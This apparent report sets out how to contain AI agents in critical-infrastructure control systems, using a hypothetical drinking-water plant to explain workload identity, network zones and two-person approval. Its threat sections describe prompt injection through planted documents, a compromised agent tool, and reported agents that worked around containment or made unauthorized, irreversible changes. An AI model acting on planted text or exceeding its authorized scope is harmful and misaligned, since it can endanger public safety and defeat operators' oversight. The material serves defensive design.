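# Workload identity, trust zones and two-person approval for AI agents in critical infrastructure

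## What these controls protect, and from what

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and networks that monitor or drive physical equipment, such as waterworks pumps, substation breakers, railway signals or production-line machines. Operators are beginning to connect AI agents to these systems. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. Tools range from database queries to commands that open valves, so a bad step can cause physical damage.

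Three controls help contain such an agent. A workload identity is a cryptographic identity that an issuing service gives a running program after checking the program's host and code. Trust zones divide a network into groups of systems with the same security needs. Each group has an enforced boundary, and the groups connect only through a few permitted, monitored paths called conduits. Two-person approval means that a change takes effect only after two authorized people each approve it.

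This report uses a hypothetical drinking-water plant as its running example. The plant's AI agent reads process data and proposes changes to the chlorine dose. Too little chlorine lets pathogens reach the taps, and too much makes the water unfit to drink.

### The plant and its network

In an OT system, sensors measure the physical process and actuators change it. In the water plant, a sensor measures the chlorine remaining after treatment, and a dosing pump adds more. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that repeatedly runs a short program to read the sensor and set the pump's speed. The value an operator tells the controller to hold is called a setpoint. Staff monitor and control the process from an operator screen, or human-machine interface (HMI). The screen is usually part of a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers readings from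 many controllers. A database called a historian stores those readings for years.

Many plants also have a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. In the water plant, it would stop the dosing pump at a fixed maximum, whatever the PLC was doing.

Engineers usually draw such a network with the Purdue model, which sorts devices into levels by their distance from the physical process. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

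| Level | Contents | In the water plant | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC for dosing | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies |
| 2 | Local supervision | Operator screen, SCADA | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Historian | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
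| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Office computers, planning systems | Language models and agents, often on exported plant data |

Most models at the lower levels are predictive models trained on numerical data. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models on which most current agents run, are typically kept in the business network. A dosing agent is an exception, because its language model, which would ordinarily run at level 4, influences what a controller does at level 1.

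### Why availability and safety come first

Switching off a suspect controller can leave operators unable to see or steer a process that keeps running, whereas switching off an office computer loses some hours of work. In CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), US agencies therefore put safety and continuous operation first when they weigh risks in a plant. Software patches wait for a scheduled outage, and a routine security scan may knock an old device off the network. The agencies rank integrity above encryption because encryption can add delay, and they prefer digital signatures partly because an expired certificate then doesn't have to stop operations.

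The age of the equipment narrows the options further. Controllers stay in service for decades, and many were designed before anyone expected attackers to reach them. Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, according to CISA and its partner agencies, and their logs are often minimal. Many embedded devices cannot run additional security software, or lose their warranty if the owner installs it. Such a PLC cannot verify who sent a command, so the check has to happen before the command reaches it. Here, the change gateway checks identity, policy and approvals, and is the only service that can pass a write command to the control system. The agencies also insist on emergency access, so any design needs break-glass access, a prearranged route that skips normal approval and leaves a record for later review.

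Attackers already exploit these weaknesses without any agent inside the plant. *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Iran-affiliated groups had disrupted controllers in several US infrastructure sectors, causing operational and financial losses. In July 2026, an attack struck the OT of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. An operator who connects an agent adds a new route to equipment that is already hard to defend.

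### What an agent does in a plant

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by cyber agencies from five countries, describes an agent as a language model joined to external tools, data sources, memory and a planning process. The term "agent workload" here means the running agent and everything that determines its behaviour: model version, instructions, tools, permissions and host.

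Every hour, the water plant's agent might query the historian for chlorine readings, flow and water temperature. It would compare them with the target, check the maintenance log for anything unusual, and draft a proposal to raise the dose from 1.8 to 2.0 milligrams per litre, with its reasons. Conventional control software would compute the same answer from the same inputs each time, but an agent may respond to identical prompts with different actions, because the model's output has a random component and the surrounding context varies.

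The harm a poor answer can do depends on how it is used. CISA and its partners distinguish passive AI systems, whose recommendations can go through a plant's existing change process, from active systems, which influence control directly and can cause problems that escalate before operators notice. They advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, and write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

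### Changes to the plant and changes to the agent

A privileged change is one that can alter the physical process, a protective function, or what an agent is able or allowed to do. The term covers changes an agent makes to the plant, such as moving a setpoint, rewriting a control program or changing an alarm limit. It also covers changes that people or other agents make to the agent workload, such as installing a new model version, editing the instructions, adding a tool or widening a permission.

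Giving the dosing agent a new tool can affect every proposal it makes from then on, but an approval rule written around setpoints will miss the change because nothing in the plant moves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example from customer support. An organization adds an outside scheduling component to an agent without reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps using permissions that the system checked only at start-up. The attacker can then invoke account-management functions and move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The damage shows up in the accounts, but somebody should have stopped the organization from adding the component.

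Plants have a procedure, Management of Change, that could cover both. Engineers, safety staff and operators review a modification before a manager authorizes it, and CISA and its co-authors want updates to access policies to go through the same process. Extending it to model versions and instructions would be a small change, though it may be awkward to enforce when vendors update AI features remotely. Plants would separately need to rank the changes by consequence to decide which require a second person's approval.

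### Error

An agent can do harm even when nobody is attacking it and its task is well defined. Language models produce plausible but false statements, partly because their training rewards answers that people rate highly more than it rewards recognizing the limits of their knowledge. Models also drift, meaning that their accuracy falls when conditions differ from those in their training data. If the water plant switched from a reservoir to a river, a learned relation between temperature and chlorine demand might no longer hold. A fouled sensor that reads low would lead even a faultless model to propose too much chlorine.

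Operators are supposed to catch such mistakes. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes the skills this requires, and recommend training staff to check outputs against other sensors or their own senses. If an approver sees only the agent's summary of a faulty reading, their approval adds little protection.

### Manipulation through text

An agent's model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text in the same context. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in that material that the model treats as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the agent itself. To target the dosing agent, an attacker could plant the text in a supplier's bulletin or a maintenance log entry.

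Prompt injection becomes serious when the agent holds privileges that the attacker lacks. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log records a trusted agent acting within its permissions, which delays detection.

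### Action beyond the authorized scope

An agent may also pursue its assigned task in a way that nobody authorized. One form of this is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of a goal but defeats its purpose. For instance, an agent told to maximize a server's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a small real case that reached the press in August 2026. An AI assistant asked to book gym classes had reportedly made unapproved changes in the booking system and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not reverse the removal.

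AI developers made more serious disclosures. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged in 2026 that their models had reached real computer systems without authorization during research or security evaluations. OpenAI's agents had worked around restrictions meant to contain them, while the other three companies traced their incidents to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's chief executive, the most severe event was a July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face.

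None of the affected systems named in the press reports was industrial. Apart from Hugging Face, most were public information services. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) covers sites of US federal agencies, including the securities regulator and the Census Bureau. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* adds a university library and an Australian health-statistics site. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, which an OpenAI agent entered in June, is separate from the systems that hold individual claims. But OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations, most of them unnamed in these reports, and Meta has not identified the company whose internal systems its model altered, so one of these unnamed organizations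 could be an industrial operator.

WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports the nearest industrial case, in which a human attacker used commercial AI models against a water utility serving the Monterrey region of Mexico. One model, on its own, identified a gateway to the plant network as a potentially critical target. The attempt to breach the OT failed, and the security firm Dragos found no evidence that operational systems had been compromised.

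These incidents can't be used to estimate how often a dosing agent would fail. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorized real-world activity in 10 of 122 evaluation runs, but Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. The incidents are still relevant to a plant because instructions to stay within a task did not reliably keep these agents within it, and a misconfigured network gave some of them a way to act outside it. The same article reports that US agencies, in voluntary practices published on 16 October 2026, now class such events as "control incidents", separate from actions that an adversary directs. The distinction matters to investigators because they may have an intruder to find only if the event was an attack.

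### Why one control is not enough

Workload identity lets other systems identify the agent making a request, trust zones limit what that agent can reach, and two people must approve a change before it happens. Each control fails in a predictable way when used without the others.

Suppose the water plant relies on identity checks alone. A sentence planted in a supplier's bulletin leads the agent to request triple the normal dose. The gateway verifies the agent's credential, confirms that the right program is running unmodified on the right host, and passes the command. The water becomes unsafe even though the check worked correctly, because the check covers the program and not the text it has just read. Two people reviewing the request could have refused it.

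Now suppose the plant relies on zones, with a single conduit from the agent's zone to the gateway. An intruder gains control of another program in the agent's zone and sends a dosing request through the same conduit. The firewall allows the request because its source and destination are both permitted. The gateway could distinguish this request from the agent's own only if the agent had a credential that the intruder's program could not present.

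Suppose two-person approval is the only control, and two operators reject a command that an agent proposes. If the agent's host has a direct network path to the PLC, the command can still get through, because the PLC accepts any well-formed write and nothing requires commands to go through the operators. A zone boundary would block that path.

All of these controls also depend on correct configuration. CISA and its co-authors caution that even physically isolated networks can become bridged to other networks, and that loose access rules undo good segmentation.

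### Three official documents and an awkward piece of advice

Most official thinking on this subject comes from three joint publications, which are guidance, not regulation. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the December 2025 guide to AI in OT. The guide accepts that AI can be useful in a plant, but asks owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. It also favours designs that send data out of the OT network over designs that give an AI system access to it.

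The April 2026 zero trust guide comes from CISA, the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State. Zero trust is an approach to security that never grants access based on network location alone, checks each request by identity and context, and assumes that an intruder is already inside. The guide says it is neither reasonable nor feasible to transfer the office version wholesale to OT. It does not discuss AI agents, so applying its advice to them takes some interpretation.

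Guidance on agentic AI followed around the start of May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it mainly about office IT, and they refer readers to the December document for governance in OT. Of the three documents, it is the most detailed on agents and the most reserved about them. All three call for human approval or formal authorization of important changes, but none of their recommendations requires two approvers.

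In their guidance on agentic AI, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Changing the chlorine dose in a town's water is not low-risk, and neither are most writes to industrial equipment. On a strict reading, an agent should have no write access in a plant.

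Yet the same agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure, and for high-impact actions they recommend prior human approval, credentials that exist only for that action, and a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. The December guide also advises owners to limit active control by AI rather than ban it. One way to reconcile the two positions is to let the agent read and propose changes, have people approve them, and allow only the change gateway to write.

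That arrangement removes the agent's direct control over the pump, but dosing is still not a low-risk task. CISA and its partners list false information given to decision makers as a hazard that can lead to unsafe operating conditions. The agent's part is low-risk only to the extent that the people who approve its proposals can recognize a bad one.

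## Deciding which changes need a second person

Approvers can examine only so many proposals carefully, so an operator has to choose which ones need a second approver. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators to make that choice, never the agent. The designers or operators have to decide in advance, because the change gateway can only enforce written rules.

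### Listing the actions and rating them

The first step is to list everything the agent can do, which is often more than its owners want it to do. Engineers can compile the list from the agent's tools, the permissions on each account it uses and the network addresses it can reach. For example, the water plant's agent needs its historian tool only to read past measurements, but if the database account behind that tool can also write, the list should include falsifying old chlorine readings. A second list covers the settings of the agent workload, including the network rules that apply to it.

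The engineers then rate each entry by its physical consequence, its reversibility and the time available to notice an error. Reversibility must cover the effect as well as the command. An operator can restore a setpoint in seconds, but nobody can recall water that has reached the taps. Suppose treated water spends about four hours in a storage tank before it flows to the town, and an instrument at the tank's inlet measures its chlorine every few minutes. A wrong dose shows up quickly, and operators have most of the four hours to shut the outlet. If somebody has raised the alarm limit on that instrument, the operators may lose that time. Changing an alarm limit has no physical effect of its own, but it deserves a high rating because it can keep operators from noticing a later error in time.

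The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rating agent actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. This section replaces likelihood with the time it takes to notice a bad change, because nobody has good figures for how often agents make errors in a plant, and an attacker who inserts text in a document can trigger an error at the worst moment.

An action can run automatically if it has no physical effect and does not change the agent's abilities or the plant's alarms. One person's approval is enough if the effect stays within limits that engineers have already analysed and operators have time to undo it. Two people must approve a change that could exceed those limits, affect the public before anyone corrects it, weaken an alarm, or alter what the agent can do. The agent should not be allowed to make some changes at all, especially changes to the equipment that protects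 the public when all other safeguards have failed.

### The water plant, change by change

Suppose the plant normally doses 1.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and its engineers have calculated that any dose from 1.6 to 2.2 keeps the water safe at expected flows and temperatures. That range is the engineered band. These figures are only illustrative.

| Change | Worst credible result | Undoing it | Time to notice | Rule |
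|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading process data | No physical effect | Nothing to undo | Not critical | Automatic, through a read-only account |
| Advising an operator | Operator acts on bad advice | Operator can ignore it | Until the operator acts | Automatic; the operator's own action follows plant procedure |
| Moving the chlorine setpoint inside the band | Smaller safety margin | Restore the old value | Hours | One approval, up to a cumulative limit |
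| Moving it outside the band | Unsafe water | Possible until water leaves the tank | Up to four hours | Two approvals |
| Editing controller logic | Pump ignores its setpoint or limits | Reload a backup, perhaps during an outage | Possibly months | Forbidden to the agent; two people approve an engineer's edit |
| Touching the safety system | No automatic stop in an emergency | Specialists repair and retest it | Possibly not before an emergency | Forbidden to the agent |
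| Changing the agent's model, instructions or tools | Every later proposal is suspect | Restore the earlier version, if the plant kept it | Days or weeks | Forbidden to the agent; two people approve |
| Changing the agent's permissions or network rules | A route around the gateway | Withdraw the access, though not its past use | Possibly not before someone uses the route | Forbidden to the agent; two people approve |

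Some of these entries are debatable, such as requiring approval for every small change to a chlorine dose. Ordinary control software already makes these changes within a set band without approval, but its outputs are repeatable, so engineers can test it more thoroughly than an agent. A plant with many months of recorded proposals would have a better case for automating small changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest increasing autonomy gradually in this way.

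The ban on editing controller logic is stricter than CISA's guide to AI in OT, which allows for AI updating control logic if safety thresholds or independent sensor readings trigger human involvement. The table forbids these edits because a fault in control logic can go unnoticed until a rare condition, such as a failed pump, exposes it. The agent may still draft an edit and hand it to an engineer.

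All the approvals in the table come from people, because two agents that run on the same model and read the same poisoned bulletin may make the same mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval by multiple agents for moderate stakes, and add a human only for high stakes.

The gateway has to classify each request itself, using the controller's address, the present value and the requested value. If it relied on the agent's description, a planted sentence describing a tripled dose as "routine" could move the request into a lower class.

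### Management of change and approval at the moment of execution

CISA's zero trust guide describes a fuller version of Management of Change, in which fellow engineers check that the change is feasible and worthwhile, and safety staff assess its effect on safety systems. Operations staff look for possible disruption and often have to request an outage. Maintenance staff consider the long-term cost and workload, and a further review covers whether the change fits the equipment's physical limits. A manager then formally authorizes the change. Staff document every decision and take a full system backup immediately before and after the change.

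This process is too slow for an agent that may propose a new dose every hour. The review board can instead approve the band, the largest permitted step and the people who may approve a move. Individual moves then rely on that standing authorization.

When two people approve a command at the moment of execution, they decide only whether that exact command should take effect now. Suppose a storm muddies the reservoir at night and the agent proposes 2.6 milligrams per litre. Two people on duty can compare the proposal with the current readings and what they know of the plant, but they could not judge a rewritten control program on the spot. The review board could, but when it meets on Tuesday it cannot know that a standby pump will be out of service on Friday, when an engineer installs the program. A logic edit therefore needs both procedures. The board reviews the design, and two people at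 installation confirm that the file matches the one the board approved, that a backup exists and that the plant is in a fit state.

Changes to the agent workload can follow the same route, but a backup is harder to keep. The plant needs to store the model version, instructions and tool list together, so it can restore an agent whose behaviour it knows. If a vendor hosts the model and retires the old version, the plant can't restore that agent, and its only rollback may be to conventional automation or manual operation. CISA and its partners advise owners to keep that option, and to negotiate control over when AI features are switched on or off.

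### The safe-action catalogue

The table is still too open to interpretation for software to enforce. Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, proposes a safe-action catalogue, which defines every permitted action before deployment. Each entry names the assets touched, expected benefit, operational side effect, required approval, maximum duration, rollback procedure and details to record. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is precise enough for the catalogue, but an entry for "Block suspicious traffic" would also have to specify the protocol, endpoints, duration and approval path.

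Ghanem designed the catalogue for a system that adjusts a plant's cyber defences, and has tried the design only in simulation. It adapts fairly easily to a setpoint:

| Field | Entry for the dosing agent |
|---|---|
| Action | Move the chlorine setpoint inside the engineered band |
| Assets touched | One setpoint on the dosing PLC |
| Limits | 1.6 to 2.2 mg/L, at most 0.2 per change |
| Required approval | One shift operator |
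| Maximum duration | 12 hours, then the operator confirms or replaces the value |
| Rollback | Restore the previous value and check the chlorine reading after 30 minutes |
| Record | Time, agent identity, old and new values, reason, approver |

The maximum duration needs the most care. Extra logging can stop after 30 minutes without harm, but a setpoint that automatically returned to 1.8 after 12 hours could leave the water underdosed if reservoir quality had worsened by then. In this entry, when the duration expires, the pump keeps its current setting and a person decides what to do next.

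A catalogue also needs something to enforce it. Ghanem places an independent check, called a safety shield, between the component that recommends an action and the equipment. If the recommendation breaks a hard constraint, the shield substitutes a fallback, such as keeping the present settings. Ghanem argues that training a model to avoid unsafe actions does not replace this check, and that the shield should be simpler and more conservative than the model. In the water plant, the change gateway would act as the shield, refusing any request that matches no catalogue entry and holding the current setpoint.

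### Too many changes in the top class

Requiring two approvals for every change could overwhelm reviewers. If the dosing agent made a proposal every hour, staff would face 48 approval decisions a day, most of them about differences too small to matter. Tired reviewers would probably approve a bad proposal along with the rest. Ghanem makes the related point that operators reject defensive tools for being noisy, and seldom for being ineffective.

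The engineered band removes most of that load. If one proposal a day falls outside it, the top class requires only two decisions a day, and the other 23 proposals need one approval each. The plant could reduce the number of approvals further by having the agent propose a change only when its recommended dose differs from the current dose by at least 0.1 milligrams per litre.

Operators should hesitate to downgrade a class of changes merely because nobody rejects them. A rejection rate near zero may mean the proposals are good, or it may mean the approvers have stopped reading them.

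### Small changes that add up

Judging each change on its own leads to the opposite error. Suppose the plant had set no fixed band and allowed any change of up to 0.1 milligrams per litre with one approval. Twelve such increases in twelve hours would raise the dose from 1.8 to 3.0. Each approver would see only a small increase, and after a shift change there might be nobody who had seen all twelve.

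A fixed band stops that climb at 2.2. It still allows the dose to go from one end of the band to the other in a few hours, a rise of more than a third, by steps that each look routine. A cumulative limit closes this gap. The water plant could require a second approver whenever a proposed setpoint would make the highest and lowest values of the past 24 hours differ by more than 0.3:

- From a steady 1.8, moves to 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 need one approval each, because the difference reaches only 0.3.
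- A further move to 2.2 is inside the band but brings the difference to 0.4, so it needs two.
- Restoring the previous value always needs only one, so that the limit does not delay a correction.

The plant needs the band as well as the cumulative limit. An agent that raised the dose by 0.1 each day would never break the 24-hour limit, but it would reach the top of the band after four days. Neither rule prevents repeated swings between permitted values, so the plant could also cap the number of changes per day. The gateway has to count changes from every source together, including those that operators enter at the screen. Otherwise, two agents could each use the full allowance.

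A read-only tool added to an agent in March and an email account added in June may each pass review, though together they let the agent send plant data outside the plant. The plant could have two people review the agent's complete set of tools and permissions after every third addition or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

### What the law requires

The operator chooses the ratings, the catalogue and the cumulative limit. The agencies' guidance is only advice, including its instruction that owners stop agents from changing their own privileges. Binding rules are less specific about agents.

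The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the bulk power system, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires owners of high- and medium-impact systems to authorize changes that alter how a cyber security control behaves, such as installing software or changing network access or authentication methods. On high-impact systems, owners must also test these changes first, except in defined emergencies, and check for unauthorized ones at least every 35 days as far as the equipment allows. Owners with only low-impact systems are exempt.

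The standard does not specify a second approver. Evidence of authorization can even include records that authorize a system to automate changes. The rule ordinarily doesn't apply to changing a process setpoint, because that doesn't change the security controls. It would probably apply to expanding an agent's network access to a covered system. An edit to the agent's instructions is harder to classify, since it could change every later proposal without altering any security control.

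FERC approved the new version in *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). Compliance becomes mandatory in 2028, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that oversees compliance. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the date as 1 April, but the rule it describes, the first quarter to begin 24 months after 26 May 2026, points to 1 July. Until then, owners authorize and document changes to a recorded baseline configuration under CIP-010-4.

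A separate standard, CIP-004, governs access and is written for people who have completed training and a background check, so it is unclear how an AI agent could qualify for access of its own. One contributor to Energy Central argues that NERC should never rewrite the standard to admit agents, because nobody can definitively audit a large language model.

None of these standards applies to a waterworks. The EU's NIS2 Directive (2022) does cover drinking-water suppliers, generally those of medium size or larger. Article 21 requires them to take appropriate and proportionate security measures, including access control, secure maintenance and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. Article 20 requires their management to approve and oversee those measures. The directive doesn't specify how many people must approve a change, although the national laws that implement it may be stricter.

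The EU AI Act (2024) treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, disregard their output and stop them. Organizations that use them must assign oversight to competent, trained people and keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Whether a dosing agent qualifies is arguable. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers health, which fits the agent well. However, a non-binding recital describes safety components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, which fits a chlorine alarm better than a dosing agent.

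These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The Act has a two-person rule in Article 14(5), but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and not AI in critical infrastructure. Under the rule, nobody may act on an identification by a high-risk system until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

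## Giving each agent an identity that can be checked

The change gateway can apply the right rule to a request only if it can identify the agent that sent it. A password or key is poor evidence of the sender's identity when several people or programs use the same one. CISA and its partner agencies acknowledge that operators in some plants share privileged accounts, and engineers in a hurry may set up software with shared accounts too.

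### Shared accounts and long-lived keys

Suppose the water plant runs three agents: one proposes chlorine doses, one schedules maintenance and one writes monthly reports. All three log in to the gateway as "ai-service", using one key that an engineer copied into three configuration files two years ago. One night, the log shows a request from ai-service for 2.6 milligrams of chlorine per litre. Nobody can tell from that entry whether the request came from the dosing agent, a malfunctioning reporting agent or an intruder with a copy of the key. The gateway also cannot enforce a rule that only the dosing agent may propose doses. Replacing the key would interrupt all three agents at once, which gives staff a reason to put it off.

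According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, attackers can steal an agent's keys or tokens when organizations leave them unchanged, share them among agents or protect them poorly. A thief who has the key can send requests from their own program, where any instruction forbidding the dosing agent to make large changes has no effect. The agencies also expect detection tools to miss an impersonator until somebody confirms an anomaly, because engineers usually tune those tools to recognize normal behaviour.

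### How a program proves what it is

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard for naming programs and issuing credentials that prove those names. The dosing agent's name might be waterplant/agent/dosing. SPIRE is software that implements the standard. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server that signs the credentials and a helper program that runs on every host. SPIRE's developers call the helper an "agent", but it is not an AI agent.

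An engineer first registers the dosing agent with the server. The registration entry links the agent's name to the conditions a program must meet to receive that name, such as running on a particular host, under a particular user account, and from a particular container image (a packaged copy of the program and the files it needs).

The helper then has to prove to the server which machine it is running on when it starts, a step called node attestation. In a rented data centre, the cloud provider can vouch for the machine. In a plant, the helper can use a private key held in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip attached to the computer. If the proof is valid, the server gives the helper a credential and sends it only the registration entries that apply to that host, so an intruder who took over the reporting agent's host could not use its helper to obtain the dosing agent's identity.

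The helper must also verify the server, using a copy of the server's certificate that engineers install beforehand. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes a setting that skips this check, but warns that an attacker between the two machines could then control the SPIRE infrastructure. The setting is meant for testing and should not be used in a plant.

The next step, workload attestation, checks the process. The dosing agent requests its identity from the helper over a local connection, without a password. The operating system identifies the calling process to the helper, which looks up that process's user account, file path or container image. If these match a registration entry, the helper gives the agent a credential that the server has signed.

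The check is as strict as the conditions in the entry. If the engineer specifies only a user account, any program that runs under that account receives the dosing agent's name. Specifying the container image's identifier is stricter, because a modified image has a different identifier.

SPIRE issues two kinds of credential, and SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists their default lifetimes. An X.509 certificate, the kind secure websites use, lasts one hour. A JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed statement that a program attaches to a request, lasts five minutes.

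The certificate lets the agent use mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that protects web traffic. Normally only the website presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides do. When the dosing agent connects to the gateway, each side sends its certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. The gateway checks that the plant's SPIRE server signed the agent's certificate, that the certificate is still in date, and that the agent's signature matches the certificate. The agent checks the gateway in the same way, so an impostor gateway cannot collect its proposals.

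An eavesdropper who copies the certificate cannot impersonate the agent without the private key, which never crosses the network. Stealing the identity therefore usually requires breaking into the host. A token offers less protection because any program that obtains a copy can use it.

### Renewal, theft and revocation

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. If theft is equally likely at any moment in the credential's lifetime, the thief can use it for half that lifetime on average. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour certificate and 45 days for a 90-day key, which is 2,160 times as long.

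The calculation assumes that the program keeps each credential until it expires, but by default the SPIRE helper replaces a certificate halfway through its one-hour lifetime. The certificate in use therefore has between 30 and 60 minutes left, and a thief can use it for 45 minutes on average. Renewing early also gives the plant time to fix a fault in the issuing server before the agent loses access.

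Even 45 minutes is long enough to send a dangerous dosing request, so the gateway has to apply its limits and approvals however new the certificate is. Short lifetimes also do little against an intruder who stays on the host. If the intruder controls the dosing agent's process, the helper will give the intruder every new certificate, just as it would give them to the agent.

Engineers can stop the renewals by deleting the agent's registration entry, but a certificate already issued still passes the cryptographic checks until it expires. SPIRE can also remove an entry automatically on a set date, though according to its documentation this is for managing data and is not a security feature. To shut out an agent immediately, the gateway has to check its own list of permitted agents on every request.

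### Acting on behalf of a person

The certificate identifies the program, but an agent usually works for a person. If the gateway checks only the agent's permissions, a junior employee can use the agent to take actions that the employee's own account forbids, which is known as the confused deputy problem. If the agent uses the employee's account instead, which security engineers call impersonation, the log attributes the agent's actions to the employee. The alternative is delegation, in which the request includes both identities and the gateway allows only actions that both the agent and the employee are permitted to take.

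Suppose Dana is the shift operator at the water plant:

| Action | Dosing agent | Dana | Agent acting for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read chlorine history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Propose a chlorine setpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silence an alarm | No | Yes | No |
| Read supplier contracts | Yes | No | No |

If a laboratory technician with read-only access used the same agent, it could not propose a dose at all.

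A program can combine the identities using token exchange. It presents the tokens it holds to a security token service, which verifies them and issues a new token for a particular purpose. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), usually called RFC 8693, defines this protocol for both impersonation and delegation. It is a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

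One request from the dosing agent might go as follows:

1. At the start of her shift, Dana signs in to the plant's identity service and authorizes the dosing agent to act for her until 18:00. The service issues a token that names her.
2. At 14:00, the agent decides to propose 2.0 milligrams per litre instead of 1.8. It sends Dana's token and its own credential to the token service, and asks for permission to propose a chlorine setpoint to the gateway.
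3. The token service verifies both and issues a new token, valid for five minutes, with Dana as the subject and the dosing agent as the actor.
4. The agent connects to the gateway over mutual TLS and sends the new token, the controller's address and the requested value.
5. The gateway compares the actor in the token with the name in the certificate. If another program had stolen the token, the two would differ and the gateway would refuse.
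6. The gateway finds the action in both sets of permissions. It reads the present setpoint from the controller, matches the request to its entry in the safe-action catalogue, and asks for one approval because 2.0 is inside the engineered band.

Dana's delegation does not count as that approval, because she gave it before she knew what the agent would propose. The approval may also arrive after the token has expired. The gateway should check again, just before it writes the new value, that Dana and the agent both still have the permission.

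The agent runs every hour, so it will sometimes have a proposal when nobody has delegated authority to it. It should then be unable to submit the proposal, and should alert the control room. Creating a permanent user called "night shift" to avoid the interruption would bring back the shared account.

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) shows a working version of this design for office documents. In the demonstration, a proxy in front of the agent service exchanges the user's token, so developers don't have to write authentication code for each agent. A separate policy lists what each agent may open. A newly deployed agent called "summarizer-everything" can't open anything until the policy grants it access. The software is not a supported product. Many of its agents are only names inside tokens and share the certificate of the service that runs them, so the certificate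 alone cannot distinguish them.

Implementations also differ in how they record the two identities. RFC 8693 puts the person in the token's subject field and the agent in its actor field, while Red Hat's example does the reverse. If a gateway built for one order received the other, it would look for Dana in the list of agents and might record the wrong party as having acted. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an early draft, proposes a common format because existing specifications do not represent delegation consistently across token types. Until suppliers agree on one, a plant that buys its agent and gateway from different companies should test this exchange before relying on it.

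### A registry of agents

Guidance on agentic AI from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners calls for each agent to have a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. It also calls for organizations to keep a trusted registry that links each identity to an authorized role, and to deny access to any agent or key not in the registry. Mutual TLS should protect every call an agent makes to another agent or service. SPIRE can supply the certificates, but its registration entries don't record what an agent may do at the gateway, so the plant must also keep that information.

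The water plant's registry entry for the dosing agent could list its name, owner, host, container image, model and instruction versions, tools, permitted actions and the people who may delegate to it. The gateway would check the entry on every request. If staff suspended the agent in the registry, its next request would fail even though its certificate was valid for another 40 minutes.

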